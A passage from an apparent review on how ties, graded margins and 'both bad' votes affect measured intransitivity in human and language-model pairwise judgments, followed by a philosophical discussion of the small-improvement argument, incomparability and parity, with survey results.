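*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on forced choices and on separate scores out of 10. On many questions where the scores were almost identical, the judge's choice of winner often changed when the researchers repeated the comparison, which is a reason for caution about such winners.

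### When a stated tie is correct

Whether a judge should declare a tie depends on the pair. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested this with answers that displayed sources and citations. They wrote five prompts that were increasingly strict about ignoring the sources and citations. All five allowed a tie, and the strictest told the judge to declare one whenever both final answers were equally correct.

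Some pairs of answers had the same content except that one displayed citations, so the correct verdict was a tie. With the plainest prompt, GPT-5.5 called a tie in only 14.2% of these comparisons on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from several articles. In the other 85.8%, it preferred the answer with citations. With a strict prompt, it called a tie in all of them.

In a second group of 100 pairs, both answers were correct but one left out a necessary step. Both human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. The second-strictest prompt allowed judges to use completeness as a tiebreaker, yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied 28.5% of the comparisons and DeepSeek V4-Flash tied 21.0%. Claude tied 42 pairs and DeepSeek tied 33. Humans had also tied about five of the pairs each judge tied, or 12% for Claude and 15% for DeepSeek. Picking pairs at random would have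 given 9%, so the judges were little better than chance at identifying pairs that humans also tied.

The answers in a third group of 100 pairs differed even less, with one slightly more specific than the other. Both annotators preferred the more specific answer in only one pair, which suggests that the difference was usually below their threshold. The judges tied 96–100% of these pairs under the middle prompts. Zhao and colleagues consider such ties potentially well calibrated, because the judges agreed with the human labels on 94–96% of pairs. But humans had tied 96 of the 100 pairs, so a judge that always answered "tie" would have agreed with them on 96%. The judges tied about as often as people did, but they may not have recognized which pairs deserved a tie.

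Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the tie rate. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude several versions of a prompt for the same 50 pairs of answers to financial questions. Under three versions that let it consider the quality of the reasoning, it judged at most 2% of the pairs to be ties. When a fourth version required a tie whenever the final answers matched, it judged all of them to be ties.

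Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost distinctions by splitting the task in two. The judge first rewrote each answer as a plain record of its facts, reasoning and missing support, leaving out the citations, and then compared the records. It chose the complete answer in at least 96.5% of comparisons. The researchers acknowledge that the judge already does part of the judging when it lists what is missing.

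### The missing comparison

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a tie option. Zhao and colleagues changed the instructions but always allowed a tie, as did TrustJudge's baseline. Brocai and Becker never allowed one. The GPT-5 experiment compared separate scores with direct comparison, which changes the whole task. There may be no published study that gives a language-model judge the same pairs with and without a tie option, as Hui and Berberich did with crowdworkers.

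*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) comes close, but for a different purpose. It compared judges' written votes with forced verdicts, taken from whichever of "A" or "B" was the more probable next word. The two methods agreed on 96.96% of judgments, which supports the forced method as a way to read a judge's preference but does not show what happens to close pairs when a judge can decline to name a winner.

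A direct test would keep the judge, responses and instructions the same and vary only whether a tie option is available. It would need to cover every pair in each triad and store the verdict from each order separately, so that researchers could tell whether the tie option had replaced swap-order ties with stated ones or created additional ties.

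## Graded margins and "both bad" options

A graded margin records how strongly a rater prefers one response over the other, and a both-bad option lets the rater reject both. Measures of intransitivity rarely accept either kind of answer. For example, TrustJudge (Wang et al.) defines a non-transitivity ratio that accepts only wins, losses and ties. Researchers therefore have to convert margins and both-bad answers into these outcomes first, and the conversion can create intransitive triads from consistent judgments.

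### From a quality difference to a grade

The usual statistical model of graded answers places cut-points along a scale of quality differences. The rater perceives the difference between two responses with some random error and gives the grade whose range contains it. Cattelan numbers the grades from the least favorable to response i up to the most favorable. The probability that i receives grade h or lower against j is then

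P(grade ≤ h) = F(τ_h − μ_i + μ_j)

where μ_i and μ_j are the two qualities, τ_h is the cut-point just above grade h, and F describes how the errors spread. The cut-points are symmetric around zero, so swapping the responses reverses the grade. With two grades and logistic errors, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With three it is the Rao–Kupper model, whose threshold is the only cut-point that needs estimating. A scale with five grades has four cut-points, two on each side of zero.

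For the Vienna survey, Cattelan estimates the "no preference" cut-point at 0.153, on a scale where London is about 1 unit above Stockholm. At that value, 12% of students should report no preference between two equally attractive universities. Milan and Barcelona are only 0.09 apart, so the model predicts 12% for them too, but 22% of students reported no preference. A single set of cut-points for all pairs evidently fits this survey imperfectly, and other versions of the model let the cut-points differ between pairs or people.

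### Turning grades into ties

Suppose a rater who makes no errors compares responses with qualities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2. She reports no preference for differences up to 0.3, "slightly better" for differences up to 1, and "much better" for larger differences. She finds the second response slightly better than the first, the third slightly better than the second, and the third much better than the first, and these grades are consistent.

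If a researcher recodes "slightly better" as a tie, the same answers become two ties and a win, which is an inequality triad. The recoding raises the rater's threshold from 0.3 to 1 after the fact. If the researcher keeps only the direction of each preference, the answers form a ranking.

Recoding also affects how many triads are intransitive when raters make mistakes. With the logistic errors used for the earlier tables, 29% of triads with these qualities would be intransitive if "slightly better" counted as a win, and 50% if it counted as a tie.

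It is not clear whether "slightly better" should count as a tie or a win, because the label can cover several states. HelpSteer3 uses it for minor differences, for matters of personal preference, and for ties that annotators break by length. A rater who could not rank the warm answer about the dog against the exact one would probably choose it too. Counting all these answers as ties discards small but real preferences, while counting them as wins includes choices based only on length.

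Recoding "slightly better" as a tie would also affect parts of the dataset differently. The most common verdicts in the general, science and coding parts were near "better" in either direction, while those in the multilingual part clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the company that supplied annotators for the other three parts may have trained them to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses differed less. If that training is the reason, recoding would produce more ties in the multilingual part even where the responses differ as much as in the other parts.

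### Do the margins add up?

Grades allow a stricter test of consistency than checking for cycles. If A is much better than B, and B is slightly better than C, then A should be much better than C. A rater who calls A only slightly better than C has given a transitive ranking, but her margins are inconsistent.

The test has to allow for the width of each grade. With cut-points at 0.3 and 1, a rater without errors could give these answers:

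| A against B | B against C | Possible answers for A against C |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | Slightly better | Slightly or much better |
| Much better | Slightly better | Much better |
| Much better | Much better | Much better |
| Much better | No preference | Slightly or much better |
| Slightly better | No preference | No preference, slightly or much better |
| No preference | No preference | No preference, or slightly better either way |

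The first three rows follow a rule that holds wherever the cut-points are. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the grade for A over C must be at least as strong as the stronger of the other two grades. Requiring the grades to add up as numbers would be too strict, because if "much better" counts as 3, two such margins add up to 6, which is not on the scale.

The test also requires raters to use the scale in the same way. Suppose A is 1.1 above B, and B is 0.5 above C. One rater, who says "much better" for any difference above 1, rates A "much better" than B and B "slightly better" than C. A second rater, who says "much better" only for differences above 2, compares A with C, which are 1.6 apart, and rates A "slightly better". The pooled margins fail the test, even though both raters saw every difference correctly and their preferences still rank A above B and B above C.

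To standardize the scale, the HelpSteer3 guidelines link it to a separate helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each response. A difference of 0 to 1 means "slightly better", 1 to 2 means "better", and 2 or more means "much better". The ranges overlap, so two annotators who agree on every score can still choose different grades. Wang and colleagues collected only two responses to each prompt, so the data contain no triads on which to test the margins.

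Grades can reveal an inconsistency even when a rater's choices are transitive. Suppose she finds one warm answer much better than another, but calls an exact answer only slightly better than each of them. Since she prefers the exact answer to the better warm one, she should find it much better than the weaker one. She may be ranking answers of the same style on a fine scale while only weakly preferring exactness when the styles differ. She may also just use "slightly" more freely when two answers are hard to compare.

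Language-model judges can supply finer margins than words, because researchers can read the probability that a judge gives to each answer. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, convert each probability p into a margin, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the Bradley–Terry model holds, these margins add up exactly. A judge that prefers A to B with probability 0.7 and B to C with probability 0.8 should prefer A to C with probability 0.90. A probability of 0.6 would keep the ranking but fall well short of the expected margin. Xu and colleagues predict each pair's probability from the other two pairs and average the gaps between prediction and observation. (The prediction formula in the paper has a sign reversed, so as printed it gives the probability for the wrong response.)

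Xu and colleagues applied this measure to the judges' comparisons of answers from several sets of three models. For GPT-4-Turbo, two of the sets had the same share of plainly intransitive verdicts, 3.98%, but the average gap was 0.112 in one and 0.122 in the other. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave intransitive verdicts on 21–23% of prompts, not far below the 25% that random forced choices would produce. When they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models, though the margins still did not always add up.

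*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports a similar difference between direction and size for JEV, a model that attaches a probability to each choice. In a complete set of comparisons among 80 responses, 639 of the 82,160 triads (0.8%) were cyclic. In a test on 11,841 ordered triples, weak stochastic transitivity held in 98.4%, but the strong version held in only 80.2%. The strong version is the strict test used in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, and a judge can fail it even when its ranking is consistent.

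JEV's probabilities predicted well which verdicts would survive a change of order. Swapping the two items reversed 37% of choices with a probability below 0.5, 11% of those between 0.5 and 0.7, and almost none above 0.85. By contrast, the judges that Yu and colleagues tested were usually more than 95% confident in each of two conflicting verdicts. Researchers should therefore check a judge's probabilities against swapped pairs before using them as margins.

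### Two questions in one answer

A rater who chooses "both bad" is judging whether the responses are acceptable, which is a separate question from which one is better. One response can be better than the other even when both are unacceptable, so a rater who can select only one option for the pair must decide which of these facts to report.

Arena voters face this choice whenever both responses are bad. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the "both are bad" option "Tie (both bad)", which suggests that it is a kind of tie. The HelpSteer3 equivalent, "Neither response is valid", is for pairs so poor that picking a winner is pointless. Annotators may use it only if both responses have a helpfulness score of 1 or 2. Wang and colleagues remove the pair if any annotator chooses this option, even if the others picked a winner.

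Recent papers still pool both-bad votes with ties. *RSI Arena* (2026), which fits its ratings the same way as Arena's leaderboard, scores either vote as half a win for each model. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) does the same when rating models, but analyzes the two kinds of vote separately elsewhere. In its log of 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so nearly half of the pooled ties would be rejections of both models.

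Pooling can create an intransitive triad. Suppose a rater compares three responses in pairs: a low one (quality 0), a middle one (0.8) and a high one (1.2). She considers a response acceptable if its quality is at least 1. If both responses in a pair are unacceptable, she says so. Otherwise, she names a winner if their qualities differ by more than 0.5.

| Pair | Without a both-bad option | With a both-bad option | "Both bad" pooled with ties |
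|---|---|---|---|
| Low and middle | Middle wins | Both bad | Tie |
| Middle and high | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Low and high | High wins | High wins | High wins |

Without the both-bad option, the middle and high responses tie and both beat the low one, so the judgments are transitive. Pooling turns the same judgments into an inequality triad. The rater sees that the middle response is better than the low one, but the pooled data do not show it.

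This happens only because she also has a tie threshold. If she named a winner for every difference, however small, the pooled verdicts would rank the acceptable responses strictly and tie all the unacceptable ones below them, so there would be no intransitive triads. With a threshold, pooling can produce inequality triads but no mixed or cyclic ones, because any response that beats another must be acceptable. The pooled verdicts would look exactly like those of a rater with an ordinary threshold and no both-bad option.

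Pooling also raises the rate of intransitivity that random answers would produce. At the vote shares in the Arena log, random answers would make 53% of triads intransitive if researchers pooled both-bad votes, compared with 44% if they dropped them. But in the example, dropping them removes the comparison between the low and middle responses, leaving no complete triad to check.

### Voters with rising standards

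Changes in the Arena votes over time suggest that voters don't click "both are bad" only when they would otherwise have called a tie, so pooling these votes with ties could hide some preferences. Chen and colleagues followed votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share naming a winner fell by 1.62 points and the share of ties fell by 0.09. If voters had only been relabeling ties, the drop should have been in ties rather than in votes naming a winner. These are net changes, so some voters may have moved from ties to "both are bad" while others moved from naming a winner to a tie, but the simplest explanation is that many voters reject both answers even when they prefer one.

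Relative judgments were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Chen and colleagues conclude that voters became harder to satisfy as better models appeared. The same voters, identified only by a code based on their network address, became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher on their first vote than newcomers in 2023. The log contains no prompt text, so harder prompts could explain part of the rise, but controlling for language, difficulty and other features of the prompts and conversations reduced it only to 1.57 points a month.

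A rising standard can change measured intransitivity even if the responses and the preferences between them stay the same. In the example, a rater who accepted anything above 0.7 would say that the middle response beats the low one, and the triad would be transitive. At a standard of 1, the pooled verdicts form an inequality triad. At 1.3, all three pairs are "both bad", so the pooled triad consists of three ties and is transitive again. A difference between pooled rates from different years could therefore reflect a change in standards instead of a change in consistency.

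### A statistical model of "both bad"

Frick and colleagues keep all four Arena answers separate. Their main system predicts from a prompt how strong each model will be on it, and one version adds an imaginary "bad" model with a fixed strength of 1. If A and B have strengths φ_A and φ_B, and λ controls how common ties are, then

P(A wins) = φ_A / (φ_A + λφ_B + 1)

P(B wins) = φ_B / (φ_B + λφ_A + 1)

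P(both bad) = 1 / (φ_A + φ_B + 1)

and a tie takes the remaining probability. When both models are very strong, the 1 in each formula hardly matters and the result is close to the Rao–Kupper model. The table below uses λ = 2.

| Strengths of A and B | A wins | B wins | Tie | Both bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25% | 25% | 17% | 33% |
| 4 and 4 | 31% | 31% | 27% | 11% |
| 4 and 1 | 57% | 10% | 16% | 17% |
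| 16 and 4 | 64% | 11% | 20% | 5% |

In the Bradley–Terry model, multiplying both strengths by four doesn't change the predictions, because only the ratio of the strengths matters. With a both-bad option, raising both strengths from 1 to 4 cuts the predicted both-bad share from 33% to 11%. The both-bad votes thus provide a zero point for quality, which comparisons alone do not.

However, the zero point shifts when voters' standards change. If voters become stricter, the formulas can account for the extra both-bad votes only by lowering every model's strength. They also imply that ties should decrease. For two equal models with vote shares like those in the Arena log, about two fifths of the extra both-bad votes should come from ties if λ stays fixed, but Chen and colleagues found that almost none did.

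### Checks that separate labels allow

If the both-bad label stays separate, researchers can test whether a rater's absolute judgments are consistent. If she has a fixed standard and always answers "both bad" when neither response meets it, her answers will follow three rules.

- A response from a both-bad pair can never win another pair.
- If A and B are both bad, and B and C are both bad, then A and C must be both bad. Unlike the rule for ties, this one allows no exception for small differences.
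- If B is in a both-bad pair but ties with C, then C must be acceptable and cannot appear in any both-bad pair.

In the example with three responses, all the rater's verdicts satisfy the rules. If she had judged the middle and high responses "both bad" but still preferred the high one to the low one, she would have broken the first two rules, but the pooled data would have shown only another inequality triad.

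If a rater says "both bad" only when she cannot name a winner, only the last rule still applies, because she can prefer a bad response to a worse one. Researchers therefore have to specify in the instructions whether "both bad" takes priority over a preference. They also need the same person to judge several pairs that share a response, which Arena's design does not provide.

Chen and colleagues recommend asking two questions about every pair, a forced choice and a separate judgment of whether each response is acceptable. The rater in the example would rank the three responses correctly and mark only the high one as acceptable. Researchers could then check that a response gets the same mark in every pairing, and that an unacceptable response is never preferred to an acceptable one. The forced choice would still make raters choose arbitrarily between equally good or incomparable responses.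 Adding a tie option to the first question would avoid that and keep ties separate from rejections.

### "Definitely better" and "bad" in practice

Search-engine researchers tried graded and "bad" answers well before the arrival of chatbots. Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008), in *Here or There*, asked six Microsoft employees with experience in judging web pages to assess results for 51 search queries. Theirs is the earlier study with trained judges that Hui and Berberich compared with their crowdworkers. It used three interfaces:

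- a five-point rating of one page at a time, from "Bad" to "Perfect"
- a forced choice between two pages
- a forced choice with an extra option to say that one page was "definitely" better

Neither forced-choice interface let assessors call two pages equal, because the researchers wanted to stop them avoiding hard decisions. Both interfaces had a "Bad" button for rejecting a single page that was clearly irrelevant, was spam or had failed to load. A page marked "Bad" did not appear in later pairs, and the researchers could assume that every other page was better than it, which saved many comparisons. This use of "bad" is clearer than a both-bad vote because it shows which page the rater rejected.

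The assessors chose "definitely" in only about 7.5% of the judgments in that interface. When one assessor called the left or right page definitely better, another assessor did the same only 25% or 13% of the time, depending on the side. Carterette and colleagues conclude that the assessors used the grade inconsistently. It was still informative, because the second assessor at least preferred the same page in 84% of these cases, compared with 72% when the first assessor had given an ordinary preference. A strong grade may be a useful sign of confidence even where raters disagree about how large a difference it requires. The extra option also added little time, with a median of 3.15 seconds per judgment compared with 2.87 without it and 6.33 for rating a single page.

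To measure transitivity, the researchers checked how often an assessor who preferred one page to a second, and the second to a third, also preferred the first to the third. This held for over 99% of triads on average, and for at least 98% for every assessor. Several features of the study would have raised these figures. The "Bad" button removed poor pages that might have been hard to rank against each other, and assessors rated about a fifth of pages "Bad" when they judged them singly. After each choice, the preferred page stayed on the screen for the next comparison, which made it easier for assessors to remember why they had preferred it. The researchers also kept each assessor's judgments separate, so disagreements between assessors could not produce cycles.

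Carterette and colleagues do not report transitivity separately for the two forced-choice interfaces. Their result therefore shows that judgments can be very consistent with these options, but not whether "definitely" or "Bad" made them more consistent. There seems to be no published experiment that compares intransitivity when human raters judge the same triads with and without graded margins, or with and without a both-bad option.

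For language-model judges, the closest study is probably *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), which includes intransitivity rates for different judging methods in an appendix. Its main results show that the effect of a finer scale on ties depends on the judge and on how researchers extract its score. When GPT-4o scored responses separately, moving from a 9-point to a 99-point scale raised the tie rate from 17% to 20% if researchers took the most likely score, but lowered it from 16% to 3% if they averaged over the judge's score distribution and rounded to the nearest point. With Llama-3.1-8B, the tie rate fell under both methods, from 35% to 24% with the most likely score and from 26% to 7% with the average.

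## The small-improvement test and what it proves

The small-improvement test helps show what lies behind an answer of "no preference", which changing the answer format does not reveal. After that answer, the researcher makes one option slightly better and repeats the comparison. If the two options were exactly equal, the improved one should now be preferred. If it isn't, they were not equal, assuming a principle of transitivity that some philosophers reject.

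Philosophers have mostly discussed the test as an argument about careers, artists and moral choices. Raleigh (2023), in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, traces it to a 1974 article by Ronald de Sousa. In de Sousa's example, a woman has no preference between $1,000 and her virtue. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so she should also prefer $1,500 to her virtue, but she doesn't. De Sousa concluded that the alternatives are incomparable.

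Joseph Raz turned the idea into a general test in 1986. In the essay collection *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz (2022) treat his test as the origin of the modern debate. According to Raz, two options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and there is or could be a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other. Ruth Chang's 2002 version compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher, then adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary.

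### The argument step by step

Let x be a successful career as a lawyer, y a successful career as an artist, and x+ the same legal career with two extra days of holiday. The argument has three premises:

- x is neither better nor worse than y.
- x+ is better than x.
- x+ is not better than y.

The small-improvement test also depends on PI-transitivity (P for preference, I for indifference), the principle that if x+ is better than x, and x and y are equally good, then x+ is better than y.

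Now suppose that x and y are equally good. Since x+ is better than x, x+ is also better than y, by PI-transitivity. This contradicts the last premise, so x and y are not equally good. Neither is better than the other, so none of the three usual relations (better, worse, equally good) holds between them. This violates completeness, a standard assumption of decision theory that one of the three always holds.

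Any real improvement will do, however small, because when two options are exactly equal, improving one makes it better than the other. A large improvement makes the test less useful, since ten extra weeks of holiday might make the legal career better than the artist's even if the original careers were incomparable.

For the same reason, the test can rule out equality but cannot establish it. If someone prefers the legal career once two extra days are added to it, the original careers may have been equal. But the artist's career may also have been better by less than the two days are worth, or the two may have been incomparable within a range so narrow that two days were enough to make the legal career better.

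Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, claim that the argument can work without transitivity. They reason that if x equals y, one can replace y with x in "x+ is not better than y" to get "x+ is not better than x", which contradicts a premise. Raleigh replies that "equals" here means "is as good as", not "is identical to". Replacing y with x is therefore legitimate only if equally good things compare the same way with everything else, and that principle entails PI-transitivity.

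### Incomparability and parity

Raz accepts the premises and concludes that no comparison is possible. Chang accepts them too, but argues that x and y may still be comparable through a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par".

Chang's main argument, as Andersson and Herlitz present it, concerns a novelist and a poet who are not equally good, though neither is better than the other. She imagines a series of novelists, each slightly worse than the last, ending with a very bad one. The poet is clearly better than the very bad novelist, so those two are comparable. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable. It follows, one step at a time back up the series, that the original novelist is also comparable with the poet. Since the two stand in none of the usual relations, some other relation must hold between them.

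The assumption about small changes is open to doubt. Similar reasoning would prove that there are no heaps of sand, because adding one grain never turns a few grains into a heap. In Chang's own chain, the poet is better than the novelists at the bottom but not better than the original novelist, so at some step she must stop being better. Chang therefore has to explain why a series of small changes can bring this about but can't make the poet and the novelist incomparable.

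Wlodek Rabinowicz defines parity in terms of rational preferences. One option is better than another if rationality requires preferring it, and two options are on a par if rationality permits preferring either. On this account, a person must prefer the legal career with extra holiday to the one without, but may rank the artist's career above both or below both. Each permitted ranking can be complete and transitive, and the pattern in the small-improvement argument appears because more than one ranking is permitted.

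Because Raz and Chang agree on all three premises, the test cannot decide between incomparability and parity. It rules out equality on either view.

### Ignorance and indeterminacy

Other philosophers think one career may be better. Donald Regan argues that a rational person should conclude only that she is uncertain which relation holds. Someone who cannot tell which of two suitcases is heavier usually still cannot tell after a coin is added to one, even though one must be heavier or the two must weigh the same. A person who notices or reports only differences above some threshold, as in a semiorder, could also give the same answers.

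A different possibility is that "better" is vague. Suppose that careers differ in comfort, which includes pay and time off, and in creative freedom. The law career scores 8 for comfort and 4 for freedom, the artist's career scores 4 and 8, and two extra days of holiday raise the lawyer's comfort to 8.2. Suppose also that the meaning of "better career" does not settle how much comfort counts, and any weight from 40% to 60% is acceptable. The total scores are then:

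| Weight on comfort | Law (x) | Law with extra holiday (x+) | Art (y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5.60 | 5.68 | 6.40 |
| 50% | 6.00 | 6.10 | 6.00 |
| 60% | 6.40 | 6.52 | 5.60 |

At every weight, x+ is better than x, but neither law career is better than art (y) at every weight or worse than it at every weight. A person who reported only what holds at every acceptable weight would say that x+ is better than x and would not rank either of them against y. Her answers would look like the three premises. Yet each weight gives a complete and transitive ranking, and the three premises are not all true at any weight. At 50%, x+ is better than y, and at every other weight, x is either better or worse than y.

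So "x is not definitely better than y" is true, but the argument requires the stronger claim that x is not better than y. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, concludes that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. Andersson and Herlitz count Johan Gustafsson among the philosophers who think that vagueness makes the argument too uncertain to justify a new value relation. *How It All Relates*, a thesis on value relations, goes further, arguing that one of the three standard relations holds in every hard case, though which one is sometimes unknown or indeterminate.

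John Broome's chapter in *Value Incommensurability* defends the indeterminacy reading. He distinguishes "soft" cases, in which the comparison is indeterminate, from "hard" cases, in which one thing is definitely not better than, worse than or as good as the other, and argues that "better" has no hard cases.

His older argument uses what he calls the collapsing principle. Suppose that art is definitely not better than some law career, but it is not definite that the law career isn't better than art. Under the principle, the law career is then definitely better. Now suppose there is a range of law careers that are definitely not better than art, worse than it or equally good, and that the range has a blurred upper edge where it is unclear whether the careers are better. Under the principle, every career in the blurred edge would be definitely better than art, so the edge could not be blurred.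 If such edges are always blurred, the range cannot exist.

Broome now accepts that the principle has exceptions. In Luke Elson's counterexample, a traveler prefers any large country to any country that isn't large and otherwise does not care about size. Ireland is not large, China is, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France may be better than Ireland. The collapsing principle then implies that France is definitely better, and so definitely large. The same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome considers the example sound but contrived, and thinks the principle may still hold in common cases.

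He relies more on the observation that hard comparisons change gradually. In the table's example, plain law beats art at half of the acceptable weights, and law with extra holiday beats it at 56% of them. Raising the comfort score above 10 would make law better at every weight. If both versions of law were definitely neither better nor worse than art, it would be harder to explain why the improved one came closer to beating it. This argument relies on what seems natural, though, and a defender of incomparability could deny that there is any such gradual change.

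Chang has objected that an arbitrary ruling can settle a vague borderline case but not a hard choice between conflicting values. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, replies that the features Chang identifies in hard choices also occur in indeterminate cases where no values conflict.

### Keeping completeness and giving up transitivity

Raleigh shows that anyone who accepts the premises can instead assume completeness and conclude that PI-transitivity is false. Since x is neither better nor worse than y, completeness implies that the two are equally good. PI-transitivity would then make x+ better than y, because x+ is better than x, but by premise it is not.

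Completeness, PI-transitivity and the premises cannot all be true, and the example alone does not show which to reject. Raz and Chang reject completeness. A critic of PI-transitivity can keep completeness and call x and y equally good. Regan keeps both principles and denies that a fully rational person would have these preferences.

Raleigh calls the standard small-improvement argument a red herring because people must weigh transitivity against completeness before it can persuade them. The usual defense of transitivity is the money pump, but Raleigh notes that money-pump arguments for transitivity assume completeness, so they do not help in choosing between the two. Some philosophers also reply that a person who foresees the trap can refuse to trade. Alleged counterexamples to transitivity include long series of tiny differences and cases in which different qualities matter in different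 comparisons. Completeness is also disputed. Raleigh leans weakly towards keeping transitivity.

How much this matters for the test depends on what "equally good" means. In the strict sense of precise equality, PI-transitivity is part of the definition, so x and y cannot be equally good. Anyone who rejects PI-transitivity has to use a looser sense, in which two options can be equally good even though improving one doesn't change the comparison. The test still rules out precise equality, but not everything that people might call a tie.

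### The exact conditions for a gap

van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly how much consistency the argument needs. They also show that one can test a pair by making an option slightly worse, or by changing it without making it better or worse.

| Change to x | Pattern that counts against equality | Principle needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better (x+) | x+ is not better than y | If a is better than b, and b equals c, then a is better than c |
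| Slightly worse (x−) | y is not better than x− | If a equals b, and b is better than c, then a is better than c |
| Equally good variant | The variant is better or worse than y | If a equals b, and b equals c, then a equals c |

Each row starts with x and y, neither of which is better than the other. They are unranked if and only if the three options satisfy that row's principle.

In the example of an equally good variant, a music lover enjoyed Bob Dylan's first two Amsterdam concerts of 2009 equally. She has no strict preference between the first concert and a 1966 performance of *Tristan und Isolde*, but she prefers the second concert to the opera because Dylan played a particular song there. If she judged the first concert and the opera equally good, and her judgments of equality are transitive, she would have to judge the second concert and the opera equally good too. Since she prefers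 the second concert, she cannot have ranked the first concert against the opera if her judgments of equality are transitive.

A weaker conclusion is that there is a gap *somewhere* among the three options. Van Hees and colleagues prove that this is true if and only if the person's judgments satisfy Suzumura consistency, which means that if a chain of "at least as good as" judgments leads from a to b, then b must not be better than a.

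The small-improvement test can reveal a gap between x+ and y even when a person has ranked x and y. Suppose she considers x and y equally good, prefers x+ to x, and does not prefer x+ to y. If she thought y at least as good as x+, she would consider x at least as good as y and y at least as good as x+, while preferring x+ to x. Suzumura consistency forbids this, so she does not think y at least as good as x+. She does not prefer x+ to y either, so she has not ranked those two.

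If the only requirement is that "better than" never forms a cycle, the person taking the test may have complete preferences. She could consider x equal to y and y equal to x+, while preferring x+ to x. This ranking is complete, and both x+ and y are at least as good as every alternative. An observer who knows only her answers to the test therefore cannot infer that her preferences are incomplete.

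van Hees and colleagues draw a surprising conclusion from this. Economists and philosophers often worry that gaps make rational choice impossible, but here the complete ranking may cause more trouble. A person who considers both x+ and x equal to y could fall victim to a money pump. Suzumura consistency rules out the circle of judgments that makes this possible. It does not by itself stop a person from swapping options she cannot rank, as Mandler's trading example shows, but nothing in her preferences requires her to make those swaps.

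### What people answer in hard cases

Messerli and Reuter tested whether ordinary people give the answers philosophers expect. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to a hard case or an easy one.

In Study 1, the hard case was a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as an artist, and the easy case was a choice between a successful legal career at Smith and Partners and one at Jones and Partners. The improvement was two extra holidays. In Study 2, the hard case was a choice between going out with friends and doing sports once a week, and the easy case was a choice between two fitness clubs for a weekly workout. The improvement was one dollar.

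Each participant answered three questions in this order: x against y, x+ against y, and x+ against x. The possible answers were "better", "worse" and "neither better nor worse". The table shows how many participants kept giving the answers expected in a hard case. Several of the counts were reconstructed from the published percentages.

| | Lawyer or artist | Two law firms | Friends or sports | Two fitness clubs |
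|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 99 | 97 | 105 | 104 |
| Called x and y "neither" | 42 | 92 | 41 | Not stated |
| Also called x+ and y "neither" | 33 | 9 | About 24 | About 20 |
| Also called x+ better than x | 20 | 1 | About 17 | 4 |

People preferred the improved option far more often in easy cases than in hard ones. Of those who had not ranked the law firms, 85% preferred the one that offered extra holidays, but only 21% of those who had not ranked law against art preferred law once it came with the holidays. In Study 2, 77% chose the improved fitness club, while 60% of those who had not ranked friends against sports still did not rank them after the improvement. Both differences were statistically significant.

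Messerli and Reuter report that, among people who had already answered "neither" twice in the hard cases, 61% in Study 1 and 71% in Study 2 violated transitivity. As a share of everyone who saw the hard case, the full pattern occurred in 20% and 16%, compared with 1% and 4% in the easy cases. Most participants in the hard cases preferred one of the original options. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the pattern exists and is more common in hard cases, but not that most people find these particular choices hard.

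The paper reports that the 61% (20 of 33 people) was not significantly above chance, but it does not state what level it assumed for chance. Random responses among three possible answers would give 33%, and 61% is clearly higher than that.

The remaining 13 people in Study 1 did not say that a law career with extra holidays was better than one without. The argument needs that judgment as a premise, so their answers do not rule out equality. Messerli and Reuter suggest that some may have wanted to look consistent, repeated their earlier answer through inattention, or thought the improvement too small to matter. Asking about x+ and x last probably encouraged repetition. But without that question, the researchers could not have separated people who found the careers hard to compare from people who did not care about two holidays.

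Breaking the rule, as the 20 people did, is also weaker evidence of irrationality than "violating transitivity" suggests. The rule is that if x+ is not better than y, and y is not better than x, then x+ is not better than x. Anyone with a complete and consistent ranking will follow it, but a person with gaps in her preferences can break it even if her "better than" judgments are transitive. If the researchers had recorded "neither" as a tie, her answers would have formed an inequality triad.

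Messerli and Reuter conclude that their data seem to refute Regan. They argue against two explanations based on ignorance. People may not know how a career would turn out, but most know what an evening with friends or playing sport is like, and the pattern appeared there too. People may also be unsure which option they prefer because the options are so close in value, but then a small bonus should have helped them decide.

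That last reply works only if the uncertainty is small. A person who is unsure whether the artist's career is much better or much worse for her will still be unsure after the lawyer gets two more holidays. The questionnaire also had no "I don't know" option, so an uncertain person might well have chosen "neither better nor worse". All the choices were hypothetical. Regan's claim is also about what a rational person should judge, so a survey of what people do judge cannot refute it.

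### Testing for strict incomparability

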